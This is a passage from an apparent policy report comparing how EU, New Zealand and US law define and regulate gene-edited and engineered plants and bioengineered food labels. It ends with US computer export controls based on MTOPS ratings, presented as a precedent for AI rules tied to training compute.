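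The Court then read the exemption narrowly because it was an exception to a protective rule. The word "mutagenesis" did not show which kinds the legislature had in mind, so the judges relied on the preamble's phrase about conventional use and a long safety record. They thought the risks of the new techniques might resemble those of transgenesis, because direct changes to a plant's DNA could have the same effects as a foreign gene, and because the new techniques could produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers than random mutagenesis. Living organisms also reproduce and cross borders, so the damage might be irreversible. The Court concluded that the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before there is proof of harm, ruled out an exemption for techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

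An irradiated plant is therefore a GMO exempt from the Directive's duties, while an edited plant is subject to all of them. The Court added that national governments could still regulate the exempt plants, as long as they respected other EU law, such as the free movement of goods.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended a different reading and saw no link between the exemption and the preamble's phrase, according to Inf'OGM. That reading is closer to the wording of the annex, where the only condition concerns recombinant nucleic acids and other GMOs. The Court's reading fits the law's purpose better, but it replaced a broad word with a vague test, because it is unclear how many years make a safety record "long". A safety record for a new technique will also be hard to build in European fields while every plant made with it needs full authorisation.

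### Precision and precaution

Many scientists scorned the ruling. EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, reported that some called it "catastrophic" or "absurd". Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling and told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

The scientific objection is that the law now exempts the technique whose results breeders know least about. Random mutagenesis makes unknown changes throughout the DNA, whereas editing makes a few changes that the developer chose and can check. If the risk comes from the changes themselves, the exempt plant's risk is less certain. If both techniques produce the same DNA, it is hard to see how one plant could be more dangerous than the other.

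The precautionary defence of the ruling is that the Court was comparing techniques, not two identical plants. Radiation gives breeders random mutations, while editing lets them change several genes together, or every copy of one gene, and do it again the next season. *Confédération paysanne case (C-528/16)*, a commentary by a legal scholar at Wageningen University, describes the newer technologies as radically altering the potency of mutagenesis. Decades of harmless irradiated crops are good evidence that such crops are safe, but weaker evidence about the safety of plants that radiation would almost never produce.

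That defence seems to justify some oversight of how developers use gene editing. It doesn't explain why changing a single DNA letter should require the same authorisation as adding a gene from a bacterium, and the 2018 ruling didn't allow a lighter check.

### The 2023 ruling on mutagenesis in vitro

The ruling also left unclear whether the Directive covered both forms of random mutagenesis, an older technique. Breeders can apply radiation or chemicals to whole plants and seeds (in vivo), or to cells in a laboratory dish from which they then regrow a plant (in vitro). In 2020 the Conseil d'État decided that the in vitro form had mostly developed after 2001 and was therefore subject to the Directive. The French authorities did not carry out the decision, partly because the European Commission opposed separate rules for the two forms. The Confédération paysanne and its allies went back to court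 seeking a financial penalty, and the Conseil d'État again referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Case C-688/21 on 7 February 2023. According to its press release on the judgment, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), breeders may alter an exempt technique to some extent without losing the exemption. They lose it if the alteration is liable to cause genetic changes that differ in kind or rate from those the established technique causes. The Court thought that the exemption would be pointless if any alteration ended it. It held that the effects of growing cells in a dish were not enough to end the exemption, since the legislature had left other techniques that may involve such cultures outside the Directive's controls. Random mutagenesis in vitro therefore stayed exempt where the same technique had a long safety record in vivo.

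For the seed industry, Euroseeds' *European Court of Justice clarifies the non-GMO status of in-vitro mutagenesis* (2023) welcomed legal clarity for varieties that had been on sale in the EU for years. Small farmers were angry, and European Coordination Via Campesina's *Dangerous and contradictory decision from EU Court of Justice on GMOs* (2023) predicted a "massive flood" of unlabelled and unassessed GMOs. The organic farming movement took some comfort from the judgment, which IFOAM Organics Europe's *European Court of Justice decision on 'in vitro' mutagenesis strengthens 2018 ruling* read as confirming that gene editing remained subject to the Directive.

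The 2023 test is an improvement on the 2018 one because a breeder can investigate in a laboratory whether two techniques cause different changes in DNA, whereas whether a safety record is "long" is a matter of opinion. The 2023 test also brought the process-based exemption closer to a test of results.

### Edits that no test can trace

Inspectors can usually identify a transgenic plant by testing for foreign DNA. If an edit changes only one DNA letter, laboratories can detect the change if they know where to look, but they can't tell whether an editing tool, a chemical or chance caused it. A network of European GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish an edited product from one with identical DNA that arose naturally or through conventional breeding.

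Any process-based definition can run into this problem. Inspectors of organic farms deal with it by visiting farms and checking records. Records are less reliable for imported seed and grain, because growers abroad may have no reason to keep them. The United States, for example, mostly regulates engineered plants under its existing laws on food and plant pests. An EU importer could unknowingly break the GMO rules, and an inspector with a sample of the grain might never find out.

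### The regulation on new genomic techniques

In 2021 a Commission study concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made by some of the newer methods. The Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023, which led to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

The new rules apply to plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen locations, or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material from the breeders' gene pool. This pool is the genetic material of the species and any others that breeders can cross with it. The finished plant must not contain genetic material from outside the pool. Transgenic plants, and all edited animals and microorganisms, stay under the old rules.

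The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, and EU law will treat them almost like conventional plants. To qualify, a plant must meet these criteria:

- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert no more than 20 letters at a time, but may delete any number.
- There may be no more than three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence, not counting changes in its introns (stretches that the cell cuts out before making the protein) or in regulatory sequences.
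- Longer insertions and replacements must come from the breeders' gene pool. They must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
- The total must not exceed 20 modifications per monoploid genome, meaning per single set of chromosomes.
- The developer must not have intended the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

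Everything else is category 2. Those plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GMO label, though the regulation lets the authorities ask for less data when the changes are simple.

Before the first field trial or sale, a developer has to show that a plant belongs in category 1. The authorities check only whether the plant meets the criteria and do not assess its risks. Food from a category 1 plant needs no GMO label, but seed bags must be labelled "NGT-1", and organic farmers are not allowed to use the plant. The lack of a label on food drew some of the strongest criticism. A statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

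### The limit of 20 modifications

The Commission's 2023 proposal allowed up to 20 modifications per plant. The final text multiplies 20 by the plant's ploidy, or number of chromosome sets, so the limit is 40 for barley, which has two sets, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six. The adjustment makes sense because a breeder who wants to switch off a gene in bread wheat may have to change it in all six sets.

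ANSES, the French agency that also criticised the EU's revised definition of nanomaterials, examined the proposed criteria in late 2023. It found that the Commission had not properly justified its limits on the size and number of genetic changes, and that the criteria did not account for the changes' possible effects. Changing one letter of DNA can disable a gene or alter how a protein behaves, while a long deletion elsewhere may have no effect. The number of modifications is a proxy for how much a plant differs from conventionally bred ones, and that difference is itself a proxy for risk.

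In its July 2024 reply, EFSA found that plants with the types and numbers of genetic changes in the proposed criteria already exist through spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis. It therefore considered it justified to treat category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones in their genetic changes and potential risks.

EFSA's reply gives the figure of 20 better support than the 50% in the nanomaterial definition had. But it shows only that 20 falls within the range that conventional breeding reaches, not that the range ends there. The exact figure is still a policy choice, since 15 or 30 might have passed the same test.

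Inf'OGM makes a different objection, arguing that its examples of plants that meet the criteria could not come from conventional selection "except by waiting billions of years". A rough calculation shows why that can be true even if EFSA is right. Suppose a particular DNA letter has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing in a particular way when a plant reproduces. On average, that change would appear in one seedling out of a billion, two such changes together in one out of 10^18, and 20 together in one out of 10^180. Breeders can collect mutations one at a time and combine them by crossing, but they still have to find each one.

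A plant can therefore have an ordinary number of changes in a combination that nature would never produce. EFSA compared the types and numbers of changes, which conventional breeding does match, while its critics are asking about particular plants. The phrase "could also occur naturally" describes EFSA's comparison badly and is probably the source of some of the anger at the law.

### A product test behind a process test

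The category 1 criteria in the EU's new genomic plant law concern the finished plant, but officials apply them only to plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. The 2001 definition of a GMO and its exemption for older mutagenesis are still in force. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* was therefore only half right in reporting that the EU would now regulate plants by their final characteristics instead of the process used to create them.

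| Plant | After the 2018 and 2023 rulings | Under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiated seed, any number of mutations | Exempt | Exempt |
| Established chemical treatment, applied to cells in a dish | Exempt | Exempt |
| One-letter edit for disease resistance | Full GMO rules | Category 1, once verified |
| One-letter edit for herbicide tolerance | Full GMO rules | Category 2 |
| Herbicide tolerance from irradiation | Exempt | Exempt |
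| Gene from a bacterium | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules |

The rules for herbicide-tolerant plants still depend heavily on how the plants are made. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that careless use of such crops can breed resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet only the edited varieties need authorisation. The Confédération paysanne's original complaint was about herbicide-tolerant rape produced by mutagenesis, and varieties made by the older methods remain outside the EU's GMO controls.

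The enforcement problem is now smaller but remains. Inspectors no longer need to find most simple edits in food, but they would still have to tell a category 2 plant with a one-letter DNA edit for herbicide tolerance from an irradiated plant with the same letter changed. The regulation requires category 2 applicants to supply a detection method, and allows the authorities to relax the method's performance requirements where the edit is not unique to that plant.

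### Updating the criteria, and the position in late 2026

This time the legislature gave the Commission a delegated power to change the criteria, including the limit of 20. The Commission must first publish a review of the scientific literature showing that the criteria no longer reflect what can happen naturally or through conventional breeding. It must also show that plants meeting the new criteria would carry similar risks to conventional ones. Ten years of harmless edited crops would not be enough to justify a higher limit, because the power depends on new knowledge about conventional breeding.

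Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a change within two months, and either can revoke the power altogether. The power does not cover the two excluded traits, so if developers come up with another trait as troublesome as herbicide tolerance, the legislature will have to pass a new law to exclude it.

The regulation also requires the Commission to report on how the law is working, between three and seven years after the first plant gets a decision, and to carry out a full evaluation two to three years after that report. The evaluation could therefore come five to ten years after the first decision.

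Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) called it the most radical change to the EU's GMO rules in three decades. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the old rules, so a European farmer with a cabbage like Jansson's needs the same authorisation as in 2018. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules, including on the evidence developers must submit.

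### New Zealand's closed list

New Zealand's High Court faced a similar question four years before the Court of Justice. The country's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 defines a GMO broadly, to include any organism whose genes have been modified by in vitro techniques. Regulations made in 1998 list techniques whose products do not count as GMOs. Scion, a state-owned forestry research institute, asked the Environmental Protection Authority whether pine trees it planned to edit with two tools older than CRISPR would be GMOs. In 2013 the authority decided that they would not, because the techniques were similar to chemical mutagenesis, which it regarded as exempt.

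The Sustainability Council, a campaigning organisation, appealed. In May 2014, in *Sustainability Council of New Zealand Trust v Environmental Protection Authority*, the High Court overturned the decision. It held that the list of exempt techniques was closed, so a technique was not exempt just because it was similar to one on the list. Only the government could add a technique, by amending the regulations.

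The judgment left the legal status of some plants from ordinary chemical and radiation treatments uncertain, because the 1998 list did not clearly cover them all. In 2016 the government amended the regulations to exempt organisms from such treatments in use on or before 29 July 1998, but left gene editing subject to the full rules. A later government introduced a Gene Technology Bill in December 2024 that would exempt some edited organisms, and in October 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended passing it with amendments.

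The two courts reached much the same result for different reasons. The New Zealand court relied on the form of the list and on who had the power to change it. The European court read the broad word "mutagenesis" on its list narrowly, based on the law's purpose. Both legal systems ended up with exemptions tied to the techniques of a particular period, around 1998 in New Zealand and 2001 in the European Union.

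New Zealand's definition was much easier to change because ministers could amend the regulations without a new act of parliament. They did so within about two years. The EU took eight years after its ruling to adopt a new law, which will apply two years after adoption. But New Zealand's ministers used their power only to protect the older techniques. They could have exempted gene editing in 2016 and chose not to, so the lack of a similar power in the 2001 Directive can't fully explain the slow pace of European reform.

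## Genetically engineered plants and food in United States law

The United States tried to regulate genetic engineering without creating a new legal category for it. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on statutes that three agencies already enforced. The Department of Agriculture was responsible for risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration for food and drugs. All three have a role in regulating corn that makes its own insecticide. The Framework was meant to focus regulation on the product and its intended use, whereas the EU chose a process-based definition.

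Using existing statutes spared Congress from writing a new law about a young industry, but it tied each agency to definitions that earlier legislators had written for other purposes. For example, a 1957 statute gave the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) authority over "plant pests," a category that does not obviously include an engineered tomato.

### The plant-pest trigger

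The current statute defines a plant pest as an organism that can injure, damage or cause disease in plants, and lists the kinds that count, such as bacteria, fungi, viruses, animals and parasitic plants. An ordinary crop is none of these. To regulate engineered crops anyway, APHIS issued a rule in 1987 that treated an engineered plant as a potential pest if its developer had used a plant pest to make it.

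According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the rule covered most engineered plants of the time because the main technique used material from plant pests. That technique relies on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its DNA into their cells. Engineers remove the tumour genes and use the bacterium to deliver the gene they want. Many engineers also used a stretch of DNA from a cauliflower virus to switch the new gene on.

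A developer needed APHIS's permission to plant a regulated crop outdoors or move it between states. From 1993, developers could also petition APHIS to stop regulating a plant, but they had to submit extensive data showing that the plant posed no pest risk. Federal Register (2026) lists six sets of amendments between 1987 and 2020, none of which replaced the trigger.

The main American rule for engineered crops was process-based, despite the Framework's emphasis on products. The leftover bacterial DNA was useful mainly because it connected engineered crops to a statute about pests, though it does not make corn infectious.

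### Herbicide-tolerant bluegrass and an edited mushroom

The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro developed a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the herbicide glyphosate. It used a gene gun to fire DNA from other plants into the grass cells on tiny metal particles. No plant pest was involved, and in July 2011 APHIS confirmed that the grass fell outside its rule. The agency also declined campaigners' request to regulate such grass as a noxious weed.

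Scotts had earlier put the same trait into creeping bentgrass, which golf courses use, and APHIS regulated that grass until 2017. Both grasses are wind-pollinated and tolerate the same herbicide, but only the bentgrass needed a permit, because a few pieces of the DNA Scotts added to it came from plant pests.

Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR-Cas9 to delete a few DNA letters from a gene for an enzyme that turns white button mushrooms brown. The edited mushroom contained no foreign DNA, and in April 2016 APHIS said that it did not need to regulate the mushroom. Two years later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms edited in this way fall under the full GMO rules.

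The mushroom raises little concern, since it is hard to see how a slower-browning mushroom could harm crops. The bluegrass is more worrying, because a herbicide-tolerant grass can become a weed that farmers struggle to kill. APHIS acknowledged in a 2017 proposal that its definition was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The definition also gave developers a reason to choose an engineering method for its legal effect. It had never been a very good proxy for risk, and it got worse as developers acquired methods that did not need plant pests.

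### Three attempts at a new rule

In the Plant Protection Act of 2000, Congress had widened the definition of "noxious weed" to any plant that can directly or indirectly harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment, among other interests. That definition could cover a troublesome engineered grass regardless of how its developer had made it. But APHIS's noxious-weed regulations list whole species or other botanical groups, so they cannot single out an engineered variety of a harmless species.

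In 2008 APHIS proposed using both powers to assess engineered plants. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. A second proposal, in January 2017, kept the noxious-weed assessment and added exemptions for plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods. It drew only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it ten months later, citing concerns that it would hinder innovation.

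The third attempt succeeded in May 2020 with what APHIS called the SECURE rule. *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives the full name as "Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient". The rule left out noxious weeds and replaced the old trigger with criteria based on the plant, its new trait and the "mechanism of action", the biochemical process by which the genetic material produces the trait.

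### The SECURE rule's exemptions

The most important exemption was for changes that conventional breeding could achieve. It applied to a plant with one of these modifications:

- a change that results when the cell repairs a targeted cut in its DNA without a template from the developer, which includes deletions of any size
- a targeted swap of a single DNA letter
- a gene already known in the plant's gene pool, or an edit that matches a version found there.

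At first a plant could have only one such modification, compared with the 20 per set of chromosomes that the EU later allowed. But the American exemption did not exclude herbicide-tolerant plants. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified, and could ask APHIS for a letter confirming it.

Two further exemptions covered combinations of plant, trait and mechanism that APHIS had already found safe, and plants that it had cleared in response to earlier enquiries. Any other engineered plant needed a permit or a regulatory status review, in which APHIS looked for a plausible plant-pest risk. The effect of the two rules on some typical plants was as follows:

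| Plant | 1987 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gene from another species, inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Regulated until APHIS grants a petition | Permit or review, unless APHIS had cleared the same combination |
| The same gene, inserted with a gene gun and no pest DNA | Not regulated | Permit or review, unless APHIS had cleared the same combination |
| One-letter edit, made without a plant pest | Not regulated | Exempt |
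| Mutant grown from irradiated seed | Not regulated | Not regulated |

The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* describes divided opinion on gene-edited plants. Some held that these plants need less scrutiny than products of less targeted techniques, while others held that all biotechnology products may present new risks and need strict regulation.

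### Why the court vacated the rule

Farming and environmental groups, led by the National Family Farm Coalition, sued to overturn the SECURE rule. On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato of the federal district court in San Francisco vacated the entire rule, cancelling its legal force.

The groups' most ambitious argument was that the Plant Protection Act required APHIS to assess engineered plants as possible noxious weeds. Donato rejected it. The Act says that the Secretary of Agriculture "may" restrict noxious weeds and "may" issue regulations, which leaves the method to the agency. But the groups won on the narrower argument that APHIS had not explained its choice. In 2017 the agency had written that looking only at plant-pest risk was "not sufficient", because some harmful plants might escape regulation entirely. The Department's inspector general had also twice urged APHIS to use its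 noxious-weed power. Yet in 2020 APHIS wrote that its existing weed regulations had "functioned well over the years", without mentioning its earlier concerns.

APHIS's lawyers replied that the inspector general's reports had assumed, without analysis, that adding noxious weeds would be better. Donato thought that answer might have been adequate if the agency had given it in 2020. A court judges a rule by the reasons the agency published with it, so a reason that first appears in a legal brief doesn't count.

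The other successful challenge was to the conventional-breeding exemption. APHIS had reasoned that such breeding had not caused plant-pest concerns, so engineered plants with the same kinds of change should not either. It relied on a 1989 National Research Council report that found the risks of conventionally bred plants manageable. But a 2002 study from the National Academy of Sciences, also in the agency's files, said it was "not scientifically justified" to assume that all conventionally bred crops have acceptable risks. The SECURE rule's explanation of the exemption did not address that finding.

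APHIS had a good answer on the substance. The same 2002 study found that genetic engineering as such presents no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding. The agency also argued that its engineering rules existed to deal with risk beyond what farmers already accept from ordinary crops. If conventional breeding is riskier than people assumed, that seems to be a reason to examine conventional crops more closely rather than to single out engineered ones. Donato did not rule out this position, but required the agency to address the contrary evidence first.

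The exemption for familiar combinations of plant, trait and mechanism survived the same challenge. It was no more certain to be correct, but APHIS had explained its reasoning. The agency had acknowledged the 2002 study, said that it disagreed, and cited 30 years of its own risk assessments. The court still struck down the whole rule, because APHIS had not explained how the court could remove only the part affected by the noxious-weed error.

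### The old trigger returns

By the time of the ruling, APHIS had exempted at least 99 engineered plants. Donato let those decisions stand, reasoning that "the egg has been scrambled", and APHIS (2024) confirmed that its earlier reviews, confirmation letters and active permits remained valid. New plants no longer qualified for the exemptions, which the agency had extended by notice to further kinds of modification less than three weeks before the ruling.

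The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the pre-2020 regulations apply again. Some plants therefore get less oversight, although the challengers had wanted more. A developer who inserts a foreign gene with a gene gun and uses no pest DNA can again fall outside APHIS's rule, as Scotts did in 2011. The SECURE rule would have required at least a review.

The regulatory burden has grown for crops that do involve a plant pest. Slides from APHIS list "petition for every new transformation event" among the current problems. A transformation event is a single successful insertion of DNA, so a company that inserts the same gene into the same crop a second time has to petition again. The agency proposes an "Efficiency Rule" that would extend one decision to later events of the same kind.

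In May 2026 the Department of Agriculture asked for public comments on a future framework, which could bring a larger change. *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* (2026), a summary by the law firm MoFo, notes that the questions raise the possibility of ending the distinction between engineered and conventional organisms. Petitions for nonregulated status continue in the meantime, including one for corn that the agency announced on 9 November 2026 (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

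### The definition of bioengineered food

Congress passed a separate statute on food labels in 2016. It required the Department of Agriculture to create a national disclosure standard for "bioengineered" food and barred states from imposing different ones. The statute defines bioengineered food as food containing genetic material that was modified through "in vitro recombinant" DNA techniques, in a way that conventional breeding could not achieve and that does not occur in nature.

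The definition therefore depends on both the finished food and how it was made. It may not cover all gene-edited food, because some editing involves no recombinant DNA. The ban on state labelling laws uses the broader phrase "genetically engineered", and the department read the difference as deliberate. On that reading, some edited foods need no federal label, and states cannot require one.

Many engineered crops reach shoppers as sugar, corn syrup or cooking oil, after refining has removed nearly all the DNA. The department's Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS) decided in 2018 that a food does not "contain" modified genetic material if the material is undetectable. A manufacturer could show this by testing the food, or by using a refining process that tests had validated.

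AMS had sensible reasons. Congress wrote "contains" rather than "comes from", so sugar should not count as bioengineered just because of the crop it came from. The agency also argued that the law does not require certainty. If a proper test finds no modified DNA, the manufacturer has proved its absence to the standard used in court.

The challengers, who were retailers and campaigners, objected that the exclusion defeated the purpose of the label. The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* calls it a "loophole" covering products such as corn and soy oils. Natural Grocers, a chain of 162 stores that tries not to sell engineered food, said it had to spend money finding out which refined products came from engineered crops.

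### "Contain" and "detectable"

On 31 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Collins, 2025) that AMS had misread the statute. The court reasoned that "contain" ordinarily means to have within, and that a substance can be present even if a particular test cannot find it. Suppose a bottle of oil has one part of modified DNA in 100,000 and the laboratory's test can detect nothing below one part in 10,000. The oil contains modified DNA even though the test will not find it.

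The agency's regulation undermined its argument about proof. It required a "sufficiently sensitive" test without defining one. It also let manufacturers keep relying on a validated process until it changed significantly, even if a newer test could find DNA in the product.

The statute requires AMS to determine "the amounts of a bioengineered substance" that make a food bioengineered, and AMS argued as a fallback that a limit of detection could serve as such an amount. Donato, who also heard this case, accepted that argument in 2022. The appeals court rejected it because AMS had not invoked this provision when it wrote the exclusion. AMS had used the provision only for a separate allowance of up to 5% per ingredient for accidental or unavoidable traces.

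But the challengers lost their broader claim that every refined food from an engineered crop must carry the label. They argued that AMS could use its power to set amounts only to add foods. Collins answered that the statutory definition already covers any amount, so a power to set amounts can only remove foods. AMS may therefore be able to restore much of the exclusion by setting a threshold and justifying it.

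### How the courts tested the two definitions

The agencies lost for different reasons. The Plant Protection Act left APHIS free to decide which engineered plants to regulate, but APHIS did not adequately explain the definition it chose. The food statute defined its key term, so AMS could not change the meaning of "contains" by adding a sentence to a regulation, however well it justified the change.

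Both courts ruled after *Chevron* deference ended, but neither treated this as permission to write the definition itself. Donato respected the discretion that Congress had given APHIS, and Collins left the choice of an amount to AMS. An agency with express power to adjust a definition still has wide latitude, provided it uses that power openly and answers the evidence against its choice. Time remains a difficulty, since APHIS needed 16 years to replace its trigger and the replacement lasted less than five years.

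The food case is moving faster. *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) reports that the challengers asked for the exclusion to end on 1 January 2028 and the government did not oppose that date. The government said it expected to issue a final rule by the end of 2026. *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the district court then ruled against the exclusion and that the department has until 2028 to rewrite its standard. If AMS sets an amount, the definition will include a threshold, and the label on a bottle of soy oil will depend on that threshold.

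## Export controls on powerful computers and chips

American export controls are the closest precedent for an AI law based on training compute, because they have long used computing power as a proxy for danger. A powerful computer can forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon, and the seller may not know which use the buyer intends. The Commerce Department therefore requires a licence to export computers above a stated level of performance to certain countries. That level measures a machine's speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, but officials can check either number without knowing the intended use.

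### Rating computers in MTOPS

In the 1990s the department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated the rating from a computer's design, without having to run a program on it, using a formula called composite theoretical performance. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that a higher rating meant greater raw speed in principle but did not measure a machine's actual performance on a given task.

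The formula counted calculations on shorter numbers at a reduced rate, with a 32-bit operation worth two-thirds of a 64-bit one. A chip that could do three 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore received twice the rating it would have had from its 64-bit speed alone. Scientific work mostly needs 64-bit numbers, so the formula increasingly overrated ordinary chips as manufacturers added fast short operations for sound and video.

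According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), the department treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a high-performance computer in 1992. Only a few supercomputers existed then, and American firms made almost all of them.

From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Tier 1 countries, which included Japan and most of Western Europe, could buy any computer without a licence, and Tier 2 countries could buy fairly powerful ones. Tier 3 had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

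### The limits for civilian buyers in Tier 3

| Date of rule | Limit (MTOPS) | Machines behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | No single model; a Stanford study had judged high-performance computers too widely available to control |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Business computers, with single chips about to pass 2,000 MTOPS |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | Servers and workstations, with single chips about to pass 5,000 MTOPS |
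| October 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of ordinary personal computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

From October 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers. The government had kept a lower limit for them partly because four-processor computers were easier to obtain or assemble than eight-processor ones. By August 2000 it no longer saw that difference, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000).

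The civilian limit did not change for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in 31 months. Officials based the new limits on the computer market. In the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), the Clinton administration reported that its security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computing power that was useful to a military and power that wasn't. It therefore looked for the level at which computers had become too common to control. The limit of 28,000 was just above the rating of the eight-processor machines that manufacturers were about to sell.

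Raising the limit kept ordinary products out of the licensing system. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. But a computer can still have military uses after it becomes common. They repeat a much-cited story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

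### Congress's notice and waiting period

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 companies exported several high-performance computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a customer was military. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

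The Act required companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover three subjects:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
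- all the potential military uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on national security.

A higher notice level took effect only after the waiting period, while the President could raise the civilian licensing limit at once, so the gap between the two grew. From August 1999 a civilian buyer in India could buy a 10,000 MTOPS server without a licence, but until August 2000 the exporter still had to give notice and wait ten days.

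The next notice level, 12,500, took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after the White House had announced an increase to 28,000. The 28,000 level took effect on 26 February 2001 and lasted 22 days. By then Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) had already set the next level, 85,000, for 20 March.

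A waiting period is reasonable when officials want to relax a security rule, because it gives legislators time to object. But six months was too long for a number that the administration was reviewing every six months.

### GAO's criticism of the increases

GAO found that the President's reports did not do what the 1997 law required. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO counted 172 military applications that users had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report justifying that limit mentioned 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect national security if Russia or China obtained such computers.

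The evidence about the market was sometimes wrong too. The administration justified the limit of 190,000 by predicting that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002, and that some of the others had no plans to make one. The prediction came from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit, and the Commerce Department did no formal study of its own.

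Defense officials told GAO that the administration had set the limit of 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what it thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs, so the limit no longer separated militarily useful computers from the rest. At best, it could keep foreign buyers from getting the fastest machines.

The Defense Department later gave a fair answer to part of this, arguing that military applications were too numerous and changed too quickly to list them all. But the law required all of them, and GAO (2006) noted that the President's report that year did not indicate that the administration had asked Congress to relax the requirement.

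### Clusters of ordinary computers

The licensing rules applied to individual machines, but a buyer could connect many small computers to work on one problem. In 1999 a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip was rated at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association. The ratings of 54 of these computers add up to about 70,000 MTOPS, though each computer is far below any of the limits in the table.

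People were already building clusters of that size from readily available parts. GAO found in 2000 that such clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. One was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. The limit could not stop people from building them unless the government controlled ordinary personal computers, which companies sold by the million.

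Processors in a cluster exchanged data more slowly than those in a supercomputer, and a cluster's operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that clusters did not provide capabilities comparable to a supercomputer's. The State Department thought that clusters had made the controls ineffective anyway. The disagreement was partly about the kind of work, since a cluster runs a problem well only if it divides into pieces that don't constantly depend on each other.

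The MTOPS rating depended heavily on the speed of a computer's processors and did not include the time they spent waiting for data from memory. Two computers with the same rating could therefore perform very differently.

### Adjusted peak performance

The government replaced the measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted adjusted peak performance, which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed the previous December. The new formula counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, so fast short operations no longer raise a computer's rating. It also gives processors different weights:

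adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors.

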